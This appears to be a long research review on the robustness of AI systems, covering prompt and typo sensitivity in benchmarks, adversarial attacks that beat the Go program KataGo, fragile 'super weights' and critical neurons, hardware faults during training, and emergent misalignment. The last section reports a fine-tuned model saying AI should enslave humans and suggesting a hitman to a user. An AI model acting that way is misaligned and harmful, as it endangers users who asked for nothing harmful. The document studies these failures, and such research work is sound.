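A model's average score can stay the same across templates even when many of its answers change. Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 80 out of a hundred right with one template and questions 11 to 90 right with another. It scores 80% both times, but 20 questions are right with only one of the templates. When Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates, 27% of the questions were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%.

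Sadrieh found the same pattern in four other models. A template was rarely the best or the worst for every question, and 54% of the variability on single questions came from how particular templates paired with particular questions. Training can reduce this variability. When a model learns from several phrasings of one instruction, the phrasings push 57% of the trained weights in conflicting directions, and ordinary training averages these conflicting updates. Sadrieh's methods resolve the conflict separately for each weight. They nearly halved the variability on single questions in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

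Hua and colleagues are therefore right that rigid scoring exaggerated the problem for anyone comparing models. Their results are less reassuring for someone who asks a question only once, because that person depends on a single answer rather than the average.

### Typos, padding and personas

Romanou and colleagues went beyond rewording in their Brittlebench tests by adding typos, breaking words apart, putting stray characters around the prompt, or telling the model to adopt a persona. The model could reason freely before putting a letter inside an answer tag, and the software read only that letter. This avoids the problem with next-token probabilities, but the software misses any answer outside the tag.

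The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks and the percentage points that three kinds of change cost each model.

| Model | Accuracy without changes | Typos | Quotation marks around the prompt | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.1 |
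| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 21.6 | 14.8 |

The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost the most accuracy. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, its accuracy fell to 10.7%, far below the roughly 20% to 25% expected from guessing. This probably means that many answers contained no readable answer letter. If so, part of the largest loss in these tests is the kind that Hua and colleagues warn about.

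Quotation marks lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points, so this weakness is smaller in stronger models, though not consistently. Qwen3 8B lost more than twice as many points as the smaller Qwen3 model.

Greater capability helps less with typos. They lower scores by between 4.3 and 9.3 points, a narrow range, and GPT-5 lost as much as Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, losing only about 2% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, but random runs of spaces inside the text lowered its score by an average of 6.5 points across the six benchmarks. The improvement looks larger when losses are measured as a share of correct answers, because typos made Llama 3.1 8B lose about 21% of its correct answers and Claude Opus 4.5 about 5%.

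These typos are far more frequent than a careless typist's. By default, each word has a 50% chance of being a candidate for errors. GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with their originals and judged that only 5 had lost information. However, the tested model had to answer without seeing the originals.

In a separate experiment, Romanou and colleagues added typos and extra spaces to prompts and deleted function words, then tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without asking it to reason step by step. The changes cut its accuracy by 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 points without it. The model made fewer errors with reasoning, but the changes raised the number of errors by about a third in both cases. The analysis excluded questions for which the software could not extract an answer, so unreadable answers cannot explain the loss.

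Word-level changes to the input caused a different problem when the models wrote code. The models copied the broken words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", for example, so the code did not run, though its logic was often right. Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 47.6% to 1.8%.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

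variance of Y = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The brittleness score is the share of the variance in a model's correctness that lies between versions of the same question, not between different questions. Suppose a model answers two questions, each asked in four ways. If it always gets one right and always gets the other wrong, its score is 0. If it gets each question right in two of the four versions, its score is 1. Its accuracy is 50% in both cases. The score was about one half for most open models and somewhat above a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because each prompt ran only once and the calculation counts any random variation between runs, including arithmetic noise, as an effect of the prompt.

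The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues tested reworded instructions but not typos. When Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions, five of their eight models lost at most 1.2 points and two improved. This fits Hua and colleagues' finding that average scores hardly depend on wording. Romanou and colleagues add that a rewrite by a language model may be easier for other models to read than one by a person.

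GPT-5 is the exception. Each of ten changes lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, including all three kinds of rewording and extra spaces around punctuation, which barely affected most other models' scores. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and because each prompt was run only once, it is hard to tell why nearly every change lowered its score by a similar amount.

### Separators, names and number formats

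A prompt often includes a few worked examples to show the model what kind of answer to give. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character separating those examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. The gap in MMLU score between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma-2 9B. Scale did not reduce this sensitivity, and on a test of common sense the gap was 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

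GPT-4o had the largest gap of all, nearly 46 points, scoring 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". The gap is less alarming given that the model averaged 69% and that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the total variance across the 30 characters. A separator picked at random would usually work fairly well, although someone searching for a bad one would find it within 30 tries.

A question mark might confuse a model when it stands between questions and answers. Su and colleagues found on a lookup task that good separators direct the model's attention to the relevant parts of the examples. Telling the model which character separates the examples raised Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points. Hua and colleagues' objection may apply to some of these gaps, because a separator can change the form of an answer as well as its content.

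Names and number formats should matter even less than separators. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) altered 677 grade-school arithmetic problems by either replacing the characters' names or rewriting the numbers, such as changing "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip whenever a model solved the original problem but failed the altered version.

| Model | All changes | New names | New number formats |
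|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

A flip rate can overstate the fall in accuracy because it leaves out problems that the model failed at first and then solved. Han and colleagues also looked for each answer only after a marker specified in the prompt, so they may have counted some correct answers as flips because the model put them elsewhere.

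To locate the failures, researchers took 60 problems per model where an irrelevant change to the input had flipped the result between right and wrong. They copied the model's internal numbers from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. Models of similar size therefore fail in different ways, and a repair at one layer that works for Llama may do nothing for the others.

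Newer and larger models have much lower flip rates in a different test. Hu and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and gave it six altered versions of each from RUPBench, an existing benchmark. Some versions shift a sentence's emphasis, for example, and others add a red herring. Qwen3 32B answered about 8% of the altered versions incorrectly, and Gemma 4 31B about 7%. The comparison with Han and colleagues is rough because the questions, alterations and scoring all differ.

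Hu and colleagues also show that whether a rewrite causes a failure depends heavily on the order of the answer options. In a further test with four different orders, 28 of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. A developer would therefore gain little by banning the wording of such a rewrite, since it is usually harmless when the options are in another order.

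### Irrelevant passages and reasoning

Unlike a typo, an irrelevant passage leaves the wording of a question intact but adds text that the model must ignore. In 2023 Shi and colleagues found that one irrelevant sentence sharply reduced models' accuracy on grade-school arithmetic. The following year Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that a single irrelevant clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%. One might expect models that reason at length before answering to do better, because they have room to notice that a passage is irrelevant.

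*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested this with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had four versions, with or without a red herring and with or without a request for an explanation. The red herring looked relevant but didn't change the solution, and was typically 37 words long in a 226-word problem. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses.

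The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average and by 27 points for the most affected model. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with it, and the other, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the drop caused by the red herring.

Rigid scoring cannot explain this loss. A language model graded most of the responses, and a second model agreed with 97.6% of its grades in a sample. The red herring still lowered scores by 10.3 points on the responses that only a model had graded.

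| Type of model | Accuracy without red herring | Accuracy with red herring | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, but calls the comparison a null result, not proof that models with and without reasoning are equally sensitive. The uncertainty is large, partly because only five models lacked a reasoning mode. The data are compatible with those five losing anywhere from about 8 points more than the reasoning models to 3 points less.

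The answer also depends on the measure. Reasoning models lose a similar number of points to models without a reasoning mode, and a much smaller share of their correct answers. But their errors grow by 34%, compared with 25% for the other models, so a company that counts errors would conclude that reasoning models are affected more.

When they failed, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer across the five attempts, while models that reason by default varied their answers slightly more. Asking a reasoning model the same question twice may therefore reveal some failures that would be missed in a model without a reasoning mode. Reading its answer is less useful for detecting failures, because the written reasoning supported the final answer about as often with the red herring as without it.

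Akimitsu's passages are written to look relevant, so they are harder to ignore than a stray quotation mark, and some of them might mislead a student too. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models are easily misled by plausible distractions than that they react to changes a person would ignore.

### Superhuman Go programs

Skill and robustness are easier to tell apart in Go than in language, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any person. Players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. An attack on a Go program tests whether excellent average play protects against a deliberate search for weaknesses, though the attack lasts a whole game and so is a much larger change than a typo.

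The target was KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, which learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Early versions tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ends the game. After Wang and colleagues blocked that trick, further training produced a better one.

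The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

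The attacker loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only by exploiting one blind spot, and training it to do so took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People can use the trick too, because it is a general plan, not a memorized sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several leading programs the same way.

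*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already begun starting a small share of its training games from positions with dangerous rings. For the second, the researchers trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense. For the third, they built a program on a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's focus on local patterns caused the weakness.

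| Defense | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to a newly trained attacker at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions | None to the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A few percent | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% to the original attacker, at 512 visits | 78% |

KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker, even though ring positions initially made up only 0.08% of its training games. But new attackers won with rings of a different size or with different stones inside them. These variations look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to defend against. One attacker found a trick that needs no ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

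The defenses made attacks harder. One new attacker, using less than 5% of the computing power used for the defense, beat the program trained over nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them, so a more efficient way to find attacks might allow a much more thorough defense.

These results fit Carlson and Doyle's account of where weak points arise. A program that plays against itself rarely faces an opponent that builds rings on purpose, so it gets little practice in handling them. The results do not show that a strong program must have this weakness. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental trade-off between playing well on average and playing safely, since a perfect player would do both. The hidden-pattern view explains less here, because the program misses a shape that people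 see easily.

### Average failures and searches for failures

Stronger models are less sensitive to irrelevant changes on average, partly because their chosen answers have a larger lead over the alternatives. Hu and colleagues tried to predict which rewrites would turn Qwen3 32B's right answers into wrong ones. Using only the right option's lead before the rewrite, they ranked a harmful rewrite as riskier than a harmless one 87% of the time. As a model learns a subject, more of its answers have a lead large enough to withstand rewrites, so fewer can change.

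On hard questions, a model's top answer again has only a small lead over the alternatives. This may be why Gemma-2 answered 86% of the sampled ARC-Challenge questions consistently across the templates but only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. A stronger model used for harder work could give as many fragile answers as its predecessor did on easier work, and a fixed benchmark would not reveal this.

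As language models become more capable, their sensitivity to formatting and padding falls most clearly, as we would expect if much of it came from immature engineering. Their sensitivity to heavy typos falls less, and a plausible but irrelevant passage lowers scores by about the same number of points whether or not a model reasons. The commercial models in the Brittlebench tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, so newer models may have improved further on typos.

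A lower average failure rate helps ordinary users much more than it protects against an attacker who searches for failures. Suppose each rewrite of a question has an 8% chance of producing a wrong answer, roughly the rate for Qwen3 32B, and that these chances are independent. An attacker who tries 20 rewrites then has an 81% chance of finding at least one that works. If the failure rate falls to 1%, the same chance of success takes about 166 rewrites. A program can try that many in minutes, so the improvement may barely delay the attacker. In practice, failures cluster on questions where the model's top answer only slightly leads the next one, so some questions would take far more attempts and others fewer.

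## Whether damage to a few weights or calculations stays contained

A language model can lose a large share of its weights and still work. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers deleted 30% to 50% of a model's weights without having to retrain it. Each unit in a network adds up thousands of products, so one wrong weight normally changes the total very little. Most of what a model has learned also depends on many weights at once, and the remaining weights can largely make up for the missing ones.

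Damaging weights at random is a fairer test than deleting them this way, because engineers start by deleting the ones they expect to matter least. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed a random 1% of the weights, about 130 million, in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its perplexity on Chinese text rose only from about 5.9 to 6.0, and changing 5% raised it to 8.0.

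They then made the same change to a different 1% of the weights, those that had moved least while they fine-tuned the model on six languages. Perplexity rose to about 62,000. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would have produced a perplexity of 32,000.

### Super weights

Changing a single weight can ruin a language model's ability to predict text. Each layer of Llama 2 rescales its input using a list of learned weights, which all start at 1 before training. When Zhao and colleagues reset the weight at position 2,100 in the second layer to 1, perplexity rose from 5.865 to 83,224. Doing the same at positions 2,800 and 4,200 had no noticeable effect, and neither did resetting position 2,100 one layer earlier.

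Mengxia Yu and colleagues later traced such collapses in several models to individual weights, which they called super weights. A language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and each layer adds its results to that list. Part of each layer expands the list and then compresses it with a matrix called the down projection, where super weights are typically found. An unusually large weight in an early layer's down projection can put an extreme value in one position of the list. Later layers only add to the list, so the value persists, and training adjusts those layers to work with it present.

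Removing the extreme value can change every other number in the list, because layers typically divide the list by its overall size before using it. Suppose 4,095 of the numbers have a size of 1 and one has a size of 640. The overall size, calculated as the square root of the average squared number, is about 10. Without the extreme value it is about 1, so after the division every other number is about ten times as large as it would have been.

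The extreme values hardly depend on the text. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through the small model OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time. They also set super weights to zero in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had published. The accuracy figures are for ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
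|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only moderately, mostly because of the scoring, which understates the damage. The software only ranks the four options by probability, and that ranking can survive even when the model gives all four a tiny probability. The damaged model's perplexity was 42,024, which is close to blind guessing for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it could hardly write a sentence.

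In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues searched for super weights by size alone and zeroed the two largest candidates, which had no effect. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 12.21, even though its largest weights (1.20) were larger than those of OLMo-1B (0.83). Size is therefore a poor guide, and the method that works is to look for the extreme values a weight produces. Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that not all language models have super weights, but this goes further than their evidence because they used the weaker search on the models where they found none.

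Changing super weights without removing them can also do harm. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only these weights and froze the rest, both OLMo models fell to the level of guessing on ARC-Easy, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. The weights had changed by about 8% on average. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised OLMo-1B's score from 60.65% to 64.18%, though they ran this comparison only once.

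### Critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for weak points among neurons by masking them, which means setting their outputs to zero. Masking a neuron damages more of the model than deleting one weight, because a neuron's output combines the effects of many weights.

To choose the neurons, they first took a 30-token passage, added strong random noise to the numbers that represent it, and measured the average change in each neuron's output over 100 repetitions. They then masked the most sensitive neuron, then the two most sensitive, and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. The result is a worst-case perturbation, although the search tries only one ordering and might miss a smaller set.

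In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the search needed to mask between 3 and 45 neurons. Masking three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, which has more than 1.1 billion by the paper's count, raised its perplexity from 10.23 to about 22,400. Gemma-7B's perplexity rose much more, from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. The paper's summary mistakenly attributes this increase of 20 orders of magnitude to the 72-billion-parameter model. A model that gave every token equal probability would have a far lower perplexity than the damaged Gemma, which must therefore have given very high probability to wrong tokens.

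As a baseline, Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in three models with about 70 billion parameters, and perplexity rose only gradually. Performance also did not collapse when they chose neurons by how active they were or by how strongly perplexity responded to them.

With their critical neurons masked, the same three models scored zero on seven benchmarks. Some were multiple-choice tests on which guessing would earn 10% or 25%, so a zero means the models no longer produced readable answers. This explains most of the contrast with OLMo-7B, which did not have to write answers.

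The collapse is also abrupt. Qin and colleagues masked every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, which normally has a perplexity of 17.9. Masking any one of them raised the perplexity to at most 18.5, and masking any three raised it to at most 24.9, but masking all four raised it to about 1.6 million. An engineer who disabled one neuron at a time would therefore conclude that none was essential.

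Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in models including Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. These three are the same as, or closely related to, models that looked immune when Subramanian and colleagues searched by size. Damaging critical neurons can make these models fail, though it may take several at once. The critical neurons stayed the same across different texts and languages, and after fine-tuning, so products built on one base model probably share them.

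### Wrong calculations during training

Random faults rarely hit the few weights whose damage would break a model. If a model has two such weights among 7 billion, a random fault in one stored weight has about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of hitting either. But a fault can also turn an ordinary number into an extreme one. In the BF16 format, eight of the 16 bits hold the exponent, which sets the scale of the number. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 7 × 10³⁶.

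Memory chips usually correct a single flipped bit. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that this protection does not cover mistakes a chip makes while calculating. Such mistakes are a main source of silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without an error message.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how faulty hardware affects training, using 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. They trained identical models on a faulty machine and a healthy one at the same time. Because they fixed the order of every calculation, all healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault.

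A training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how much and in which direction to adjust each weight (the gradient). The faulty machines mostly made few errors, in irregular bursts, but some wrong values were off by factors of 100 or more. The error in the gradient as a whole never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient.

The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, looked normal throughout pretraining, but the weights on the faulty machines moved steadily away from those on the healthy machine. The speed was similar on most faulty machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only starts the divergence and that the training process then amplifies it.

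Hardware faults can change a model's weights without making it less accurate. When fine-tuning a Mistral model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's model. Their answers differed from that model's no more often than those of a model trained on the same examples in a different order.

But on one task the loss spiked on three machines. Two of the runs recovered, but on the third machine the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% on the healthy machine. The same faulty machine produced normal models for other tasks, so the damage depended on when the fault occurred and what the model was learning.

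### Which faults fade and which last

Real faults are hard to control, so Altenbernd and colleagues simulated them by flipping bits during matrix multiplication while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead corrupted the outputs of particular parts of the network.

| Fault | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Flipped sign or low-order digit | No measurable change in the loss |
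| Wrong content passed between tokens, or wrong output from the feed-forward part of a layer | A large spike in the loss, which mostly fades |
| Wrong choice of which tokens to draw on | Little change at the time, but the largest difference at the end |
| Large error in the gradient | A rise in the loss over several steps, then a partial or full recovery |
| A result that is not a valid number | Training can stop |

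The third row describes faults in queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly a token attends to each earlier one. The model converts them into shares that add up to 1, so even a wildly wrong query cannot send an extreme value onward. Instead, the model attends to the wrong tokens, and training adjusts its weights accordingly. Xia and colleagues followed these runs for only 800 to 950 steps and kept adding faults during that time, so "lasting" does not necessarily mean permanent.

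Gradient errors do more harm because they go straight into the weights. To limit them, most training programs shrink any gradient whose size exceeds a threshold τ, multiplying it by τ divided by that size. Altenbernd and colleagues noticed that this safeguard fails when a fault makes the size infinite. The factor becomes τ/∞, which is 0, and the program discards everything it learned from that batch of examples. In a large training run, one defective chip could waste the work that thousands of healthy ones did in that step.

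The damage also depends on how often faults occur. In the smallest model, the final loss was 4.30 both with no faults and with a fault in one step out of a thousand. It rose to 4.33 with a fault in one step out of a hundred, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step. A single fault lasting one step had no measurable effect on the final loss, but one lasting nine steps raised it to 4.35. Training can evidently recover from an isolated error if enough fault-free steps follow. Faults are much rarer in real training runs than in these stress tests, but real runs also use far more chips that can fail.

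### Detecting a fault and repeating the step

Ma and colleagues tried to detect calculation errors with checksums, which are extra rows and columns that should add up correctly after a matrix multiplication, but found them unreliable on their faulty machines. They suggest having a spare machine repeat part of the work and comparing the results.

Altenbernd and colleagues instead detect faults by their effect on training. Their program checks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates, taking jumps in the gradient into account, and repeats the latest step when it finds one. This slows training by about 1%. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.26. The two smaller models also recovered fully. Without the repairs, the faults had set training back by the equivalent of 3,000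 to 4,000 of its 10,000 steps.

This test favored the method. The injected errors were large, and Altenbernd and colleagues switched the faults off while the program repeated a step, whereas a defective chip might make the same mistake twice. Xia and colleagues later tried the method on Llama 3.2 1B. Faults with only ten wrong values each were harder to catch, and the method reduced the increase in perplexity from 4.04 to 2.49. Faults with 100,000 wrong values each made unprotected training break down completely, but the method held the increase to 1.25, less than with the smaller faults.

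Their own system, TrainSDC, calculates queries and keys twice and compares the results, since faults there leave so little trace. Elsewhere in the forward pass, it looks for abrupt changes in the size of a layer's output. To protect gradients, it multiplies them all by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass and divides by the same factor before updating the weights. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges a number, while the reverse flip shrinks it, which does little harm. Gradients are usually tiny, so the relevant bits are often 0 and a flip is likely to enlarge them. Scaling the gradients up sets more of these bits to 1, so more of the flips shrink a number instead.

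With this protection, ten wrong values per fault caused no measurable increase in perplexity, and 100,000 caused an increase of about 0.17. The protection slowed training by 1.65% in Llama 3.2 1B and by 6.76% in Qwen3 0.6B. It limited the damage even though the check on layer outputs detected only 35% of the small faults in the Llama model and 15% in the Qwen model. Rescaling the gradients, which does not detect faults, alone cut the Llama model's perplexity increase from 4.04 to 0.07. Here too, the program repeated each flagged step without faults.

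### Missing values and extreme values

The effect of damaging a few weights can depend on how large the changes are. In a repair experiment from November 2026, described in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters. They used random values that were typically 200 times as large as the matrix's normal ones. The copy's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 58.5% to 0%. Weaker noise in the same place did not break the model.

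They then gave the undamaged model access to the copy and told it only that some values were corrupt. It first guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers, but its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with that matrix's median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than 163 in any other. The model capped the extreme values in that matrix and, as a precaution, in 19 others, which brought the copy's accuracy to 33.0%. Three smaller models from the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, failed at the task.

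When Fan and colleagues applied the cap only to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. The eight damaged rows still held random numbers, but now of a more normal size. Losing the original weights in those rows lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, so most of the failure had come from the extreme size of the values that replaced them.

The other 19 matrices, all in the first 11 layers, had been undamaged, and trimming their largest weights caused a 22-point drop. Such a drop would be expected if some of those weights were super weights. A rule that treats every extreme value as damage will also remove the few that the model needs.

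### How well this fits the robust-yet-fragile prediction

Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimized tolerance predicts broad tolerance with a few fatal points. The contrast between damage to 1,000 random neurons and damage to three selected ones fits that prediction about as clearly as any result could. It is much sharper than the uneven concentration that Nayak and colleagues found in their models of the cell cycle.

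The theory explains why losing an important weight can make a model fail, but it is less able to explain why models tolerate random losses. Ordinary training does not delete weights, so we wouldn't expect it to protect a model against losing an important one. But we wouldn't expect it to protect against random losses either, and models withstand those very well. They probably do so because they have more weights than they need, not because of the targeted protection that the theory describes.

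Some evidence suggests that training creates the weak points. The fatal weight in Llama 2 started at 1, and setting it back to 1 ruined the finished model, so the rest of the network must have come to depend on its new value. A stronger test would be to zero the same few weights at many stages of training and see whether the harm grows faster than the model improves.

Other results suggest that a good model does not have to be this fragile. Qwen2.5-32B predicted the test text better than the related 72-billion-parameter model, with a perplexity of 7.40 against 10.23. It was also harder to break. Qin and colleagues had to mask 45 of its neurons instead of three, and its perplexity then rose only to 101.

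Protection also adds little overhead once someone knows which parts to protect. An operator can keep a second copy of a few super weights and regularly check it against the original with almost no extra work, and TrainSDC's protection reduced training speed by less than 7%. Finding those parts is difficult. Searching by size missed them in five models, and disabling neurons one at a time would have missed them in Llama-3.2-1B.

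## Whether a quirk in the training data stays contained

Random damage to a model's weights usually has little effect. A change to the training data has a larger effect, because each example adjusts many weights together, and those weights also affect other behavior. Millions of ordinary examples might outweigh a quirk in a few, or the quirk might change behavior that seems unrelated to it.

A quirk in the training data sometimes stays contained and sometimes spreads. Most of the evidence comes from experiments where researchers planted the quirk on purpose. In the best-documented accidental case, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often, which did little harm.

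### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each reply consisted only of code with a security flaw and did not mention the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. It also suggested hiring a hitman when a user said she had had enough of her husband.

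Emergent misalignment is Betley and colleagues' term for broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. They measured it by asking models eight open questions many times each. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 on coherence and, separately, on agreement with human values. They discarded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if their values score was below 30. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

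The eight questions were a selection that showed the effect clearly. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the insecure-code model's rate was 5.7%, hardly more than the 5.2% for a model trained to comply with harmful requests. But that model does what a malicious user asks, whereas the insecure-code model still refuses most such requests and gives harmful answers to users who asked for nothing harmful.

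Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users openly asked for flawed code, for example to use in teaching. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the replies matters more than their content. A helpful assistant has good reason to write flawed code for a teacher who needs an example, but not to slip it into a beginner's program.

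The researchers surveyed experts before publishing their first results in February 2025, and the responses showed that the effect was highly surprising. The researchers had found it by accident, and according to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they know of nobody who had predicted behavior of this kind. A reviewer who had read all 6,000 examples would probably have expected the model to write bad code but do nothing worse.

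The effect was nearly absent in weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini and reached about 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1, but that trend may not continue. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, excluding items on the same subject as the training data. Susceptibility varied widely, and the two newest models were the least susceptible. Models trained on the same prompts with harmless replies showed almost no effect, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the test questions can explain it. However, the researchers ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so one unusual run could change a model's ranking.

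### Why the broad change is easier to learn

In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) points out that nothing in the training data favors a model that learns to write flawed code but otherwise stays the same. Insecure code is unlikely from a well-behaved assistant and more likely from a malicious one, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Malice limited to coding would fit the training examples, but they all contain insecure code, so none of them penalizes malice elsewhere.

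A small linear model shows why the broad change is also the cheaper one. Suppose the internal numbers for every prompt have a part that all prompts share, of length a, and a part specific to the topic, of length b. Fine-tuning has to push replies to coding prompts toward harm by an amount T. The smallest adjustment to the weights that does so also pushes replies on other topics, by

T · a² / (a² + b²)

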